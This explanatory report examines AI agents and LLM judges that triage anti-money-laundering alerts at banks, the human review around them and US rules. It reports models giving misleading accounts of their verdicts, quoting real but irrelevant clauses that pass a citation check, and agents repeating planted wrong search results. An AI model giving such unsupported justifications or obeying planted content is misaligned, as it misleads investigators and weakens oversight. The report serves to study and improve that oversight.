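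Other studies suggest that a stronger model isn't a complete fix. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen models a tool that predicts the subject of a research paper from its citation links. Agreement with the tool rose from about 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% for one with 7 billion. In 83% of queries, the larger model read the tool's answer and stopped without requesting an available score that flags likely errors.

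Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted plausible wrong answers in newer models' web search results. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the planted answer about half the time. They repeated it in 33% to 40% of cases even on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Across the study's 14 other models, an instruction to verify results reduced the problem.

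Neither study used risk scores or bank files, so the rates won't carry over. But a bank can run the same kind of test on its own agent by changing only the risk score in the files for a few hundred old alerts and counting how many recommendations change.

### Real quotations from the wrong clause

The pipeline checks the judge's citations by searching for the quoted words in the retrieved documents and removes any quotation it can't find, which catches invented text. It removed at least one citation in 37 of 160 assessments, and all 202 remaining citations matched a real passage.

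To test whether the judge uses the clauses it quotes, Chaughule and colleagues kept the facts of each readable case, hid the score, and replaced the clauses with ones about a different typology. The student's file, for example, would come with guidance on falsely priced shipping invoices. The deployed judge still flagged 90% of the violating cases, compared with 100% with the right clauses. Llama 70B flagged at least 97%. The rate fell sharply only for Qwen 14B with the neutral prompt, from 99% to 41%.

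The models often quoted one of the wrong clauses word for word as the basis for those flags: in 50 of 123 for Llama 8B, 103 of 138 for Llama 70B and 87 of 98 for Qwen 14B. All of these quotations passed the check because the words were in the documents.

The flags may have been correct, since the violating cases did break a rule. But the stated reason was wrong, and an investigator who trusted it could copy it into the report. The gate is unlikely to catch this error because it compares the verdict with the clauses but receives no description of the customer's activity. It can't detect that a clause about shipping invoices is irrelevant to a student.

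Lawyers face a related problem. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives the example of a court filing that cites a real case correctly but attributes to it a statement the opinion doesn't contain. A text search would catch that error but not a genuine quotation about a different situation, so somebody has to read the clause alongside the facts.

Developers seldom measure whether an agent's verdict depends on the rule it is given. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) lists seven compliance systems whose evaluations cover accuracy but not this dependence. A simple test is to swap the rule for another. If an agent gives the same verdict with guidance on money mules as with guidance on shipping invoices, the guidance didn't determine the verdict.

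### Hiding the score

Chaughule and colleagues changed the system's structure instead of following the common advice to tell the model to ignore known biases. In their blind-first design, the judge receives no scores and no fields that reveal a case's label, and the wallet rule runs separately. If their results differ, or the gate finds a flag unsupported, the case goes to a person.

An experiment on a different task supports keeping earlier results out of a model's prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked GPT-4.1 to recheck 222 marketing messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw only the message, and 11.3% when the prompt included the earlier label and a note that this was a revision. An agent that reviews another agent's level-one decision could be affected in the same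 way. (People defer to machine advice too, so the order in which an investigator sees things may also matter.)

The blind-first design changed a lot, but not always for the better. The table gives the share of samples that reached a person, either for review or as an escalation:

| Judge and design | 80 licit cases | 8 illicit cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 50% | 35% |
| Qwen 14B, original | 57% | 45% |
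| Llama 8B, blind-first | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 14B, blind-first | 73% | 100% |

Without a score to follow, Llama flagged every case, so the design only exposed its failure to distinguish illicit cases from licit ones. Qwen did better. All eight illicit cases reached a person, but so did nearly three quarters of the licit ones. Eight illicit cases are also too few to show how many Qwen would catch in general.

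Qwen's apparent judgment was also suspect. Even after losing access to the scores, Qwen flagged 72% of the licit cases with high scores but only 37% of those with low scores.

The evidence still contained traces of the scores, because the investigator agent had seen them and this affected how it worked. A program was given only the form of the evidence, such as the number of wallet lookups and tool errors. Shown one licit case from the high-scoring group and one from the lower-scoring group, it would pick the high-scoring one 80% of the time, compared with about half by chance.

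The search for clauses also depended on the score. On the readable cases, the pipeline's queries found 14% of the applicable clauses, while queries built from the facts found 52%. The pipeline's queries also returned the same clauses for a violating case and its compliant twin, so the judge had little chance of using the regulations to tell the two apart.

To hide the score properly, a bank would have to keep it from the investigator agent and the clause search as well as the judge. In the student's case, the agent would receive her transactions and profile, but not the 0.93 that triggered the alert. The bank would bring the score back in only after the agent had given its view.

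### How far the results reach

The judges in this audit are small or old by late-2026 standards. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, dates from 2024. Current frontier models would probably do much better on the readable cases. The researchers wrote those cases without help from compliance officers, and some repeat the wording of the clauses they break, which makes the cases easier than a bank's files.

A better model would help less when the evidence has no readable meaning. Bank records include names, stated incomes and payment messages, which give a bank's agents an advantage over the Bitcoin judge. An agent loses that advantage if it receives only a score and a list of coded features.

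The researchers also ran a version of the pipeline on simulated bank transfers with realistic amounts, currencies and payment formats. It flagged seven of 20 laundering transfers, six of them through a substitute for the wallet rule, and one of 40 low-scoring licit transfers. On its own, the judge flagged one of the 20 laundering transfers, 13 of 40 high-scoring licit transfers and none of the 40 low-scoring ones. Most of the detections again came from a rule, and the judge again followed the score. However, the simulator's creators planted the laundering patterns, and real criminals may not follow them.

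Chaughule and colleagues also ran brief tests on two published systems, using Llama 8B in place of the original models. One was RiskTagger, the agent that grades the risk of cryptocurrency accounts. When they reran 40 addresses with identical inputs, the grade changed for 21 of them, but the final label rarely changed. The published code converts every grade above "no suspicion" to the same label, so this fixed rule determined the final label more than the grading did.

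The other, OCR-APT, detects computer intrusions. A detector selects suspicious activity and a language model writes a report on it. The researchers passed 26 examples straight to the model, 18 of them harmless, and it described all 26 as attacks. The equivalent in a bank would be a drafting agent that writes a convincing narrative about any customer whose file it receives. Banks can test for that by giving the agent files that investigators have already cleared.

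### What a bank would have to record

A vendor's audit log can show that the judge flagged the student, the gate approved and the rule fired, but only rerunning the case without the judge can show whether she would still have been flagged.

Language models are unreliable at finding the step that caused a failure by reading the log. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best such attempts on a standard benchmark identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. The step that carries out a bad action is easy to find, but the decision behind it often came earlier. If an agent wrongly closes the student's alert, the mistake may have been an earlier search that didn't look for other customers paying the same account.

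Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, lists 12 things that a system's records need for this kind of analysis. Nobody has yet tried the full list on a live system. Together with the failures that Chaughule and colleagues found, it suggests that a bank should keep at least the following for each case, whatever its legal record-keeping duties:

- the output of every component, including those that did nothing;
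- the exact text each model received, after any cuts;
- the scores and earlier verdicts that each component could see;
- the versions of the models, prompts, rules and thresholds;
- the results of every database query and web search, with the time.

The first item is easy to overlook. Chaughule and colleagues' early logs recorded the gate's result only when it cancelled a flag, so the researchers could answer some questions about those cases only with a range. The last item matters because data changes. If the foreign account's score was 0.93 on March 2 and is 0.71 by June, a rerun in June that queries the live system will not trigger the wallet rule, and the bank might wrongly conclude that the judge made the decision.

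Language models can also give different results on the same input. A single rerun with a different result therefore proves little, so Chaughule and colleagues sampled the judge five times per case. Mahale also recommends recording the source of each random choice, so that a rerun can change one step and keep the other random choices the same. Recording this takes almost no effort if a team builds it into the system's design, but the team can't recover the information later if it wasn't recorded.

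Finally, a rerun must not repeat actions in the outside world. If the agent asked another bank about the people who sent the student money during the original investigation, the rerun should use the stored reply instead of sending a second request.

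## What human reviewers check and what they miss

Rerunning a case can show why an agent closed it, but only after somebody suspects the decision was wrong. Banks, like other users of agents, mostly rely on people to flag possible mistakes. In a study of 86 deployed agent systems, summarised in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. How well this protects a bank depends on which cases its reviewers see and whether they notice the errors.

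### Five kinds of check

A bank can place people around an agent in five main ways:

| Check | What the reviewer sees | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every SAR | The draft and its evidence | False statements, and reports the bank shouldn't file | Alerts the agent closed |
| Review of every escalation | Each alert the agent escalated | Harmless activity that looked suspicious to the agent | Alerts the agent closed |
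| Sampling of closed alerts | A few closed alerts, with the agent's reasons | Wrongly closed alerts that fall in the sample | Most rare errors |
| Blind second review | The alert and records, without the agent's answer | Wrong decisions with a persuasive explanation | Errors the reviewer would make too |
| Testing on known cases | The agent's answers on old alerts with known outcomes | A high miss rate, or a decline after an update | Types of crime the bank has never recognised |

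If the agent reports the student but leaves out the three other students, the BSA officer could catch the omission at sign-off, but only by looking beyond the draft. If the agent decides she was organising a trip and closes the alert, the officer never sees it. Some European rules require that a person be able to intervene, but nobody can intervene in a case they don't know about.

### A hundred missed alerts

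In a hypothetical example, an agent handles 10,000 alerts, of which 500 should be escalated. It misses 20% of those and wrongly escalates 10% of the rest.

| | Deserve escalation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Agent closes | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |

These error rates are assumptions, but they are plausible, since the best model in Randall's report on L1 AML Bench passed only 43% of its attempts.

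Investigators who review all 1,350 escalations can throw out the 950 false alarms. The BSA officer then signs off on the SARs that result from the other 400. Neither the investigators nor the officer sees the 100 missed alerts, so even with perfect sign-off the bank would overlook a fifth of the activity it should have investigated.

The 100 misses are among the closed alerts, where they make up about 1.2% of the total. If the bank samples 2% of closed alerts, its reviewers look at 173, which contain two misses on average. The chance that the sample contains none is

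(1 − 100/8,650)¹⁷³ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every miss. If reviewers recognise only half of them, the chance that they report none rises to about 37%.

The bank also learns little from finding two misses. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with about 12 to 350 missed alerts in total. If the agent's misses doubled to 200, a 2% sample would still contain two or fewer of them nearly a quarter of the time.

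Reviewers can find no errors in a sample even when the agent makes them. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. So if reviewers find no errors in 300 sampled cases, the error rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 86 misses among 8,650 closed alerts. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the bank would need 3,000 sampled cases without an error.

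Because nearly all closed alerts are harmless, the error rate among them can be low even when the agent misses many of the alerts that matter. In the example, an error rate of 1.2% among closed alerts means the agent missed 20% of the alerts that mattered. A manager who sees only the 1.2% could easily conclude that the agent is working well.

The bank can find more misses for the same effort by sampling the closed alerts where the agent is most likely to be wrong. Suppose half of the misses are among the 865 closed alerts for which the agent had the weakest evidence. A sample of 173 from that group would contain ten misses on average, compared with two in a random sample of all closed alerts. Bretton's confidence bands are meant for this kind of targeting. But a targeted sample won't find cases where the agent was confidently wrong, and it doesn't measure the overall error rate, so the bank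 still needs some random sampling.

Targeted review also works only if the agent's confidence predicts its errors well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%, probably because the second was better at flagging its doubtful answers.

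Testing the agent on known cases measures its miss rate more quickly. If the bank reruns 100 old alerts that led to SARs, an agent with a 20% miss rate will close about 20 of them, which is a much clearer result than two misses in 173.

### When the bank doesn't act on the sample

Sampling helps only if someone acts on the results. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes a failure to do so in *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2026).

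Merrill, a broker, used the monitoring system of its parent, Bank of America. The software grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. Only groups that scored 20 or more went to investigators, and the software retired the alerts in the other groups after 13 months.

The two companies regularly sampled the groups that scored below the threshold of 20 to estimate how many would lead to a SAR. From at least April 2020, the samples showed that certain low-scoring groups would often lead to one, in some instances more often than groups above the threshold. The companies didn't lower the threshold until December 2023. After they went back through the low-scoring groups, Merrill filed numerous SARs. According to the SEC, Merrill had failed to report hundreds of millions of dollars in suspicious activity. Merrill settled without admitting the findings.

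The order doesn't mention a language model, but an agent that closes alerts has the same effect as the threshold. The sampling correctly identified the groups that needed attention. A bank can make such results harder to ignore by deciding in advance how it will respond to them. For example, it could require staff to recheck every closed alert of a given type if a sample contains more than three misses.

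Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* reports that a later, much larger penalty alerted compliance officers to the risks of lacking "empowered in-house investigators" and proper oversight of monitoring technology. Reviewers are not empowered in this sense if they find suspicious activity that was missed but can't get a threshold changed.

In May 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. According to the OCC's *Consent Order*, the bank's automated triage system closed a very high percentage of all alerts, including some it should have escalated, because of faults in its logic, data and method. The OCC also found that the bank's internal auditor didn't identify the weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering program and failed to test high-risk areas effectively.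 The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

The OCC ordered the bank to hire an outside consultant to look for past activity that the bank should have reported and to check whether the SARs it had filed were accurate. Such a look-back can find alerts that every other check missed, but often long after the money has gone.

### Whether people notice a machine's errors

No published experiment appears to measure how often the person signing off on a SAR catches an AI agent's error. Gabani found evidence from human reviewers or users in only three of 18 works on fraud and investigation, and none of the three tested SAR sign-off. The six investigators who worked with Naik and colleagues rated the quality of drafts, which is a different task from finding planted errors. The closest evidence comes from fraud analysts and from people checking other kinds of machine output.

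*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that over-reliance on a machine, often called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. People may follow wrong advice, as when an investigator copies an invented transfer into a SAR. They may also miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out, as when an investigator never looks for the other students because the draft doesn't mention them.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three professional fraud analysts on real payments to an online retailer. The analysts had to accept or decline each payment. They worked first from the payment data alone, then with a fraud score from a model as well, and finally with the score and an explanation of it. Three methods supplied the explanations, so the last row gives a range:

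| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Good payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43.0–50.3 |

Half the payments were frauds, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. With the score, the analysts worked 25% faster but were little more accurate than guessing. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, although the improvement was not statistically significant.

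The result has several weaknesses. The researchers used only payments that the model was unsure about, so its score could add little information. The stages always came in the same order, so other changes between them may have affected accuracy. The drop in accuracy was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08). A later experiment with three fraud analysts, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), found that they caught similar shares of fraud with and without a score. A score doesn't always do harm, but these studies give a bank no reason to assume that it helps.

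Agents add a written argument, which can be more persuasive than a numerical score. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examined an agent that could depart from a fraud classifier's result and justify doing so. The agent's coherent explanations led to misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgment. The paper suggests measuring how much people rely on a system's answer separately from how much they rely on its explanation.

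A much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, involved work closer to checking a draft SAR. It asked 2,784 people to check AI-extracted figures against tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. They could accept a figure or flag it as wrong. According to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people corrected fewer errors if a correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

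If a bank's review screen lets reviewers approve a draft with one click but requires a written reason to reject it, busy reviewers have an incentive to approve. The bank could make the effort more equal by asking reviewers to select the records that support the main claims before they approve.

How often people follow wrong AI advice also depends on who is checking it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public did identification tasks with advice from an AI. When the advice was wrong on an easy task, about 8% of the cadets followed it, compared with 18% of the public. Beliefs about AI made no clear difference here, unlike in the greenhouse gas experiment. The cadets' training may explain their lower rate, but they differ from the public in many other ways.

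*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three others with a similar design found much weaker evidence of bias. This is encouraging for banks, since a BSA officer is an expert doing familiar work, with good reason to care about the result.

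But the officer may have 40 drafts to read that day. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review of research on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under mental strain. An expert with a long queue could therefore do worse than the experts in these experiments.

### Making a review more than a signature

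*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that asking people to decide before they see a machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance on it. The blind-first design for an AI judge applies the same idea. At the bank, the investigator would look at the student's transactions and record a provisional view before opening the agent's findings.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can also use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. An investigator who has already written "probably a group trip" might dismiss the agent's correct warning about the other three students.

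*Trusting the Tool* also notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. Linking each sentence of a draft to the matching transaction makes checking easier, but a page of fluent reasoning without links probably doesn't.

Reviewers have a harder job when the agent is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI's answers and concludes that they are difficult to help when they know the AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." In the invented example, 70% of escalations are false alarms, so investigators have constant reminders that the agent makes mistakes, but a BSA officer who has read 200 accurate drafts in a row has had no such reminder.

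A bank can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. It might take 50 drafts, change one fact in each, such as the number of transfers, and mix them into the normal queue. If reviewers catch 35, they are catching 70% of that type of error. The bank should also delete a connected account from some drafts, because omissions are probably harder to notice than wrong numbers. It must make sure it never files an altered draft.

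### The case for lighter review

The experiment that shows the danger of deferring to a score also provides some of the best evidence for lighter review. The three analysts Jesus and colleagues studied caught only 36% of the frauds without help. On payments that all three reviewed, any two analysts agreed about 77% of the time. If a bank's staff already miss 20% of the alerts that deserve escalation, an agent that also misses 20% doesn't make detection worse.

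Adding more human review might not fix the problem either. Suppose the bank in the invented example has people recheck all 8,650 closed alerts, at half an hour each, and they perform like the unaided analysts. They would spend 4,325 hours, find 36 of the 100 misses and wrongly escalate about 1,350 harmless alerts. (Those analysts had only difficult payments to judge, so the real result would probably be better, especially on false alarms.)

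Reviewers presumably also get worse at this work as the day goes on, though there is less evidence of this from AML teams. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems* notes that earlier research studied trust, decision fatigue and the clarity of explanations separately, even though they affect one another in practice. It also lists as an open question how analysts rebuild trust after an AI makes an error. A team that has just found a bad mistake might reject good recommendations for months.

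Banks could reasonably move human reviewers from routine approvals, where they may add little, to checks that find more errors.

### Deference and lost practice

The argument against lighter review depends partly on whether a bank has people review fewer cases or spend less time on each one. The experiments give more reason to worry about spending less time. The fraud analysts worked faster and made more mistakes when they could see a score, and people in the greenhouse gas experiment corrected less when correcting took more effort. A reviewer who approves 100 of the agent's decisions in an hour is likely to catch fewer errors than one who works through two cases from the beginning without seeing the agent's answers, at least if errors are common enough to turn up in two cases.

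Only 1.2% of closed alerts are misses, so two thorough reviews will nearly always find none. The bank needs to do enough of these reviews to form a useful sample.

Having people review fewer cases also reduces on-the-job training, because many investigators learn through level-one review. In the example, the agent closes 8,650 alerts, and the other 1,350 reach staff with the evidence already gathered and a conclusion attached. A new investigator may rarely work through an ordinary student's account from scratch. They would then have little sense of what normal activity looks like, so they would struggle to notice what is missing from the agent's file on the student with 41 senders.

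This concern rests more on reasoning than on data from AML teams. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people who got fluent help from a language model felt they understood a lot but learned the least. That research concerns learning something new, so it is better evidence about trainees than about whether experienced investigators lose skills they already have.

In *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, Karataev (2026), an AML analyst at Citi (American Banker, *Mikhail Karataev*), argues that success in AML work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust what a machine has produced. That skill is at risk because an investigator who has never searched for connected accounts will find it hard to notice that an agent skipped the search.

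A bank could preserve some of that practice by having people investigate a random 5% of alerts from scratch, with the agent's answers hidden until they finish. In the example, that would be 500 alerts and 250 hours of first reviews. About 25 of the alerts would deserve escalation, and the agent would have missed about five of those. Junior staff would learn to investigate without help, and an experienced colleague could examine each case where their answer differed from the agent's.

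## United States rules on programs, records and models

Most of these checks are optional in the United States. The Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to have an AML program with certain minimum contents, but it doesn't require the bank to sample an agent's closed alerts or plant errors in the agent's drafts. In 2025 and 2026, federal agencies also relaxed some requirements around these programs and proposed to relax others, which leaves more choice to each bank.

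### The proposed program rule

The main proposal comes from FinCEN (2026), which published it on April 10 for banks and ten other kinds of financial institution. It splits the duty to have an effective program into two parts. A bank *establishes* a program by designing it with four elements:

- policies, procedures and controls based on an assessment of the bank's own risks;
- independent testing;
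- a compliance officer located in the United States;
- ongoing staff training.

The bank then *maintains* the program by carrying it out "in all material respects".

Regulators could act on any failure to establish a program. Once a bank has properly established one, they could take enforcement or significant supervisory action under the program rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out, not for "isolated, technical, or immaterial" lapses.

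An agent could cause a failure in the design of a bank's anti-money-laundering program or in how the bank carries it out. Suppose a bank lets its agent close any alert under $15,000 with no later check, and the agent closes the alerts on dozens of money mules. A regulator could treat that as a design failure, and then wouldn't have to show that it was significant or systemic. If the bank's policy instead requires staff to recheck 5% of closed alerts, but nobody does so for six months, the design may be sound. The regulator would then have to show that the lapse was significant or systemic.

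One wrongly closed alert would normally count as isolated, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. If an update makes the agent accept "group trip" as an explanation for every student, each closed alert looks minor, yet the same fault affects hundreds of them. FinCEN's examples of serious failures include monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions, and warnings that a bank consistently ignores. The triage system at Community Federal Savings Bank, which the OCC found had closed alerts it should have escalated, seems close to the first example. The sampling results that Merrill and its parent failed to act on for years resemble the second. (The higher threshold covers only banks, so a broker such as Merrill wouldn't benefit from it.)

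FinCEN lists adopting new risk-mitigation technology among the changes that may require a bank to update its risk assessment. If a bank replaces its level-one reviewers with an agent but keeps its old assessment, it might no longer have a properly established program, and would then lose the protection of the higher threshold.

The proposal would also give FinCEN a say in how other agencies supervise banks. FinCEN has delegated bank examinations to regulators such as the OCC. Before using that delegated authority to take a significant supervisory action, a regulator would have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice, share the relevant evidence and consider FinCEN's view of the bank's program. The regulator would still make the decision, and could shorten the notice period to deal with an unsafe practice. Informal comments from examiners wouldn't require notice. FinCEN expects the regulators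 to adopt a similar procedure for actions under their own laws.

The OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the regulator of credit unions jointly proposed rules on the same day as FinCEN, to keep their requirements consistent with its proposal, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule on July 7. None of these rules appears to be final, since Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), dated October 26, still describes them as proposals. FinCEN's version would take effect 12 months after the final rule is issued, so even a rule issued in December 2026 wouldn't bind banks until December 2027.

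### How using AI would count in a bank's favor

FinCEN encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI but doesn't require any particular technology. It promises that if banks "responsibly experiment with innovative technologies", they won't face a greater risk of regulatory action solely for using them.

Under that promise, FinCEN wouldn't penalise a bank "solely" for using an agent, but it could still act if the agent closed large numbers of alerts that should have led to SARs.

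FinCEN also proposes to count AI use in a bank's favor. When its director decides whether to act against a bank, or reviews another agency's plan to do so, one factor would be whether the bank has done innovative work with "demonstrable outputs evincing the effectiveness" of its program. The notice gives examples in brackets: "including effective use of artificial intelligence, federated learning, or other advanced monitoring tools". (Federated learning lets several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data.)

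A bank wouldn't earn this credit just by buying an agent, because it would have to show results. A time saving like FNBO's probably wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't show that the bank catches more crime. FinCEN has asked for comments on how the director should weigh such results, so this part may change.

### Closed alerts without a record

Under FinCEN's October 2025 guidance, banks don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN says this is meant to stop them spending resources on work that doesn't give law enforcement the information it needs. The change could save a lot of time, since by FinCEN's earlier estimates institutions spent roughly 1.4 million hours on this documentation in 2019.

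Those estimates assume that a person writes the record. An agent can log its queries and results as it works, and storing the log costs little, so the main reason for dropping the paperwork hardly applies to agents. The guidance contains no exception for them.

Suppose the agent closes the student's alert on March 2 because it concludes that she was organising a trip. The bank files no SAR, so the five-year duty to keep a SAR's supporting documents doesn't apply. Under the October guidance, the bank also doesn't have to record a reason. The 41 transfers remain in her account records, but no SAR rule appears to require the bank to keep the agent's searches, the risk score it received or the software version it ran on. If police arrest one of the other three students in September, the bank may be unable to tell whether the agent missed the connection or found it and dismissed it.

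A short voluntary note such as "Payments consistent with a group trip" would probably satisfy the guidance, but an auditor couldn't tell from it what the agent had checked.

The law still requires independent testing of the program, and FinCEN lists this testing as one way a bank may learn that its program is failing. To test how well the agent closes alerts, an auditor needs the records that the bank doesn't have to keep. Rerunning old alerts wouldn't replace those records, because the software and the data may have changed since March.

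Since February 2026, the OCC's procedures for community banks with up to $30 billion in assets have let examiners rely more heavily on satisfactory independent testing, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*. If the auditor who did the testing looked only at cases that led to SARs, an examiner who relied on it would also miss the alerts the agent closed.

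A regulator could argue that existing law already requires some record. A bank must have a system of internal controls, and a control that nobody can check is hard to defend. But the regulator would probably make that argument only after something had gone wrong, when the bank could no longer recover the missing data.

In its proposal, FinCEN asks which parts of a program a bank should have to put in writing, possibly including monitoring settings and escalation procedures, and whether to drop the writing requirement altogether. Even if a bank had to document those settings and procedures, the documents would cover how it set up the agent but not what the agent did with the student's alert.

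Banks also have a reason to keep fewer records. A log showing that the agent found the other three students before closing the alert would be evidence that the bank had reason to suspect her. The log would also help the bank fix the fault, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer that the bank not keep it.

### Model risk management leaves agents out

US bank regulators also have principles for checking software, called model risk management. Under these principles, people who didn't build a model validate it by examining the reasoning behind its design and comparing its results with what happened. The bank also monitors the model in use and documents how it works. For the scoring model that flagged the student, a validator might ask why a sudden rise in the number of senders should suggest laundering, and test the model on old alerts.

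An agent that closes alerts seems to need these checks at least as much, but the current guidance doesn't cover it. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced guidance from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both for that reason. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

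| Software in the student's case | Covered by the April 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule flags her for having more than 20 new senders | Usually not |
| A scoring model rates her account as unusual | Yes |
| An agent gathers evidence and closes or escalates the alert | No |
| A language model drafts the narrative | No |

So the guidance may apply to the software that raises her alert, but not to the agent that can close it.

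The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and FNBO is just above that threshold. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but may criticise it if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

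The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on model risk in anti-money-laundering (AML) systems. FinCEN never joined the agencies' general guidance on models, and in its April proposal it shares some of the industry's doubts about applying that guidance to AML work. FinCEN says the approach may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted to address illicit finance risks", and says it plans to work with the agencies on the problem.

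Banks are still expected to supervise agents, even though the guidance excludes them. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, points out that the guidance tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for tools outside its scope. Examiners are asking about agents too. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask banks about AI governance, vendors and kill switches during routine examinations.

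The OCC (2026) filled part of the gap on November 4 with a framework for examiners on "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, regardless of the software's sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

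By that reasoning, an agent that closes alerts on its own needs stricter controls than one that drafts narratives for a BSA officer to review. The framework has sections on human control, testing, documentation and vendors, but it creates no new duties. Banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

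State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. Banks can read these documents too, so it would be sensible for them to prepare answers to the questions.

### When a vendor supplies the agent

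A bank that buys an agent from FIS or Bretton keeps its legal duties. The April guidance discusses how to validate vendors' products but excludes agents, so a bank has to look elsewhere for advice on buying one. Tyche Consulting says the agencies' June 2023 guidance on third-party relationships still applies to models that a bank uses through a vendor. That guidance covers the whole relationship, from planning and due diligence through the contract and ongoing monitoring to termination.

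Due diligence on an agent should include testing it on the bank's own past alerts. The contract needs to cover automatic updates like Bretton's. A bank could ask for advance notice of updates and time to repeat the test before using a new version on live alerts.

The contract should also specify who keeps the agent's logs. A bank that leaves its vendor without copying the logs could lose the best evidence of how the agent handled thousands of cases.

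FinCEN's proposal would also limit who can test the program. An outside tester must not have a conflict of interest, such as having helped develop the controls it tests. A vendor that tuned the bank's agent therefore shouldn't carry out its independent test. For the same reason, an outside tester shouldn't rely mainly on scorecards, such as Bretton's, that the vendor's software has filled in.

A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get all these terms. The OCC has asked community banks about their experience with core system providers and other vendors, but that inquiry gives banks no new rights.

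A bank cannot give an AI agent the role of compliance officer. Under a 2020 law, the duty to run an AML program must rest with, and be performed by, "persons in the United States" whom regulators can reach and supervise. FinCEN applies this to the compliance officer and would let staff and contractors outside the country do some of the work. By the same logic, an agent can probably carry out tasks within the program, but the bank must still name an individual responsible for it.

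### Sending SAR data to a vendor

Whether a bank may share case data with a vendor depends partly on what the data reveals. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the regulators' September 2026 statement on SAR confidentiality, the law forbids disclosing a SAR, or information that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying facts, transactions and documents.

The student's 41 transfers are therefore not secret under the SAR rules, although ordinary privacy law still protects them. A draft narrative that names her is much more sensitive, because anyone who reads it will learn that the bank has filed a report or is preparing one. So is a log entry that reads "recommend filing". Even a list of cases closed without a SAR could be revealing if her case were the only one missing.

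The secrecy rule doesn't mention software vendors, but it also binds firms that act for a bank, so a vendor acting for a bank may presumably handle SARs if it keeps them secret. On a cautious reading, the vendor should use the data only to do the bank's work. Using draft SARs about the bank's customers to train a product for other banks would be much harder to justify.

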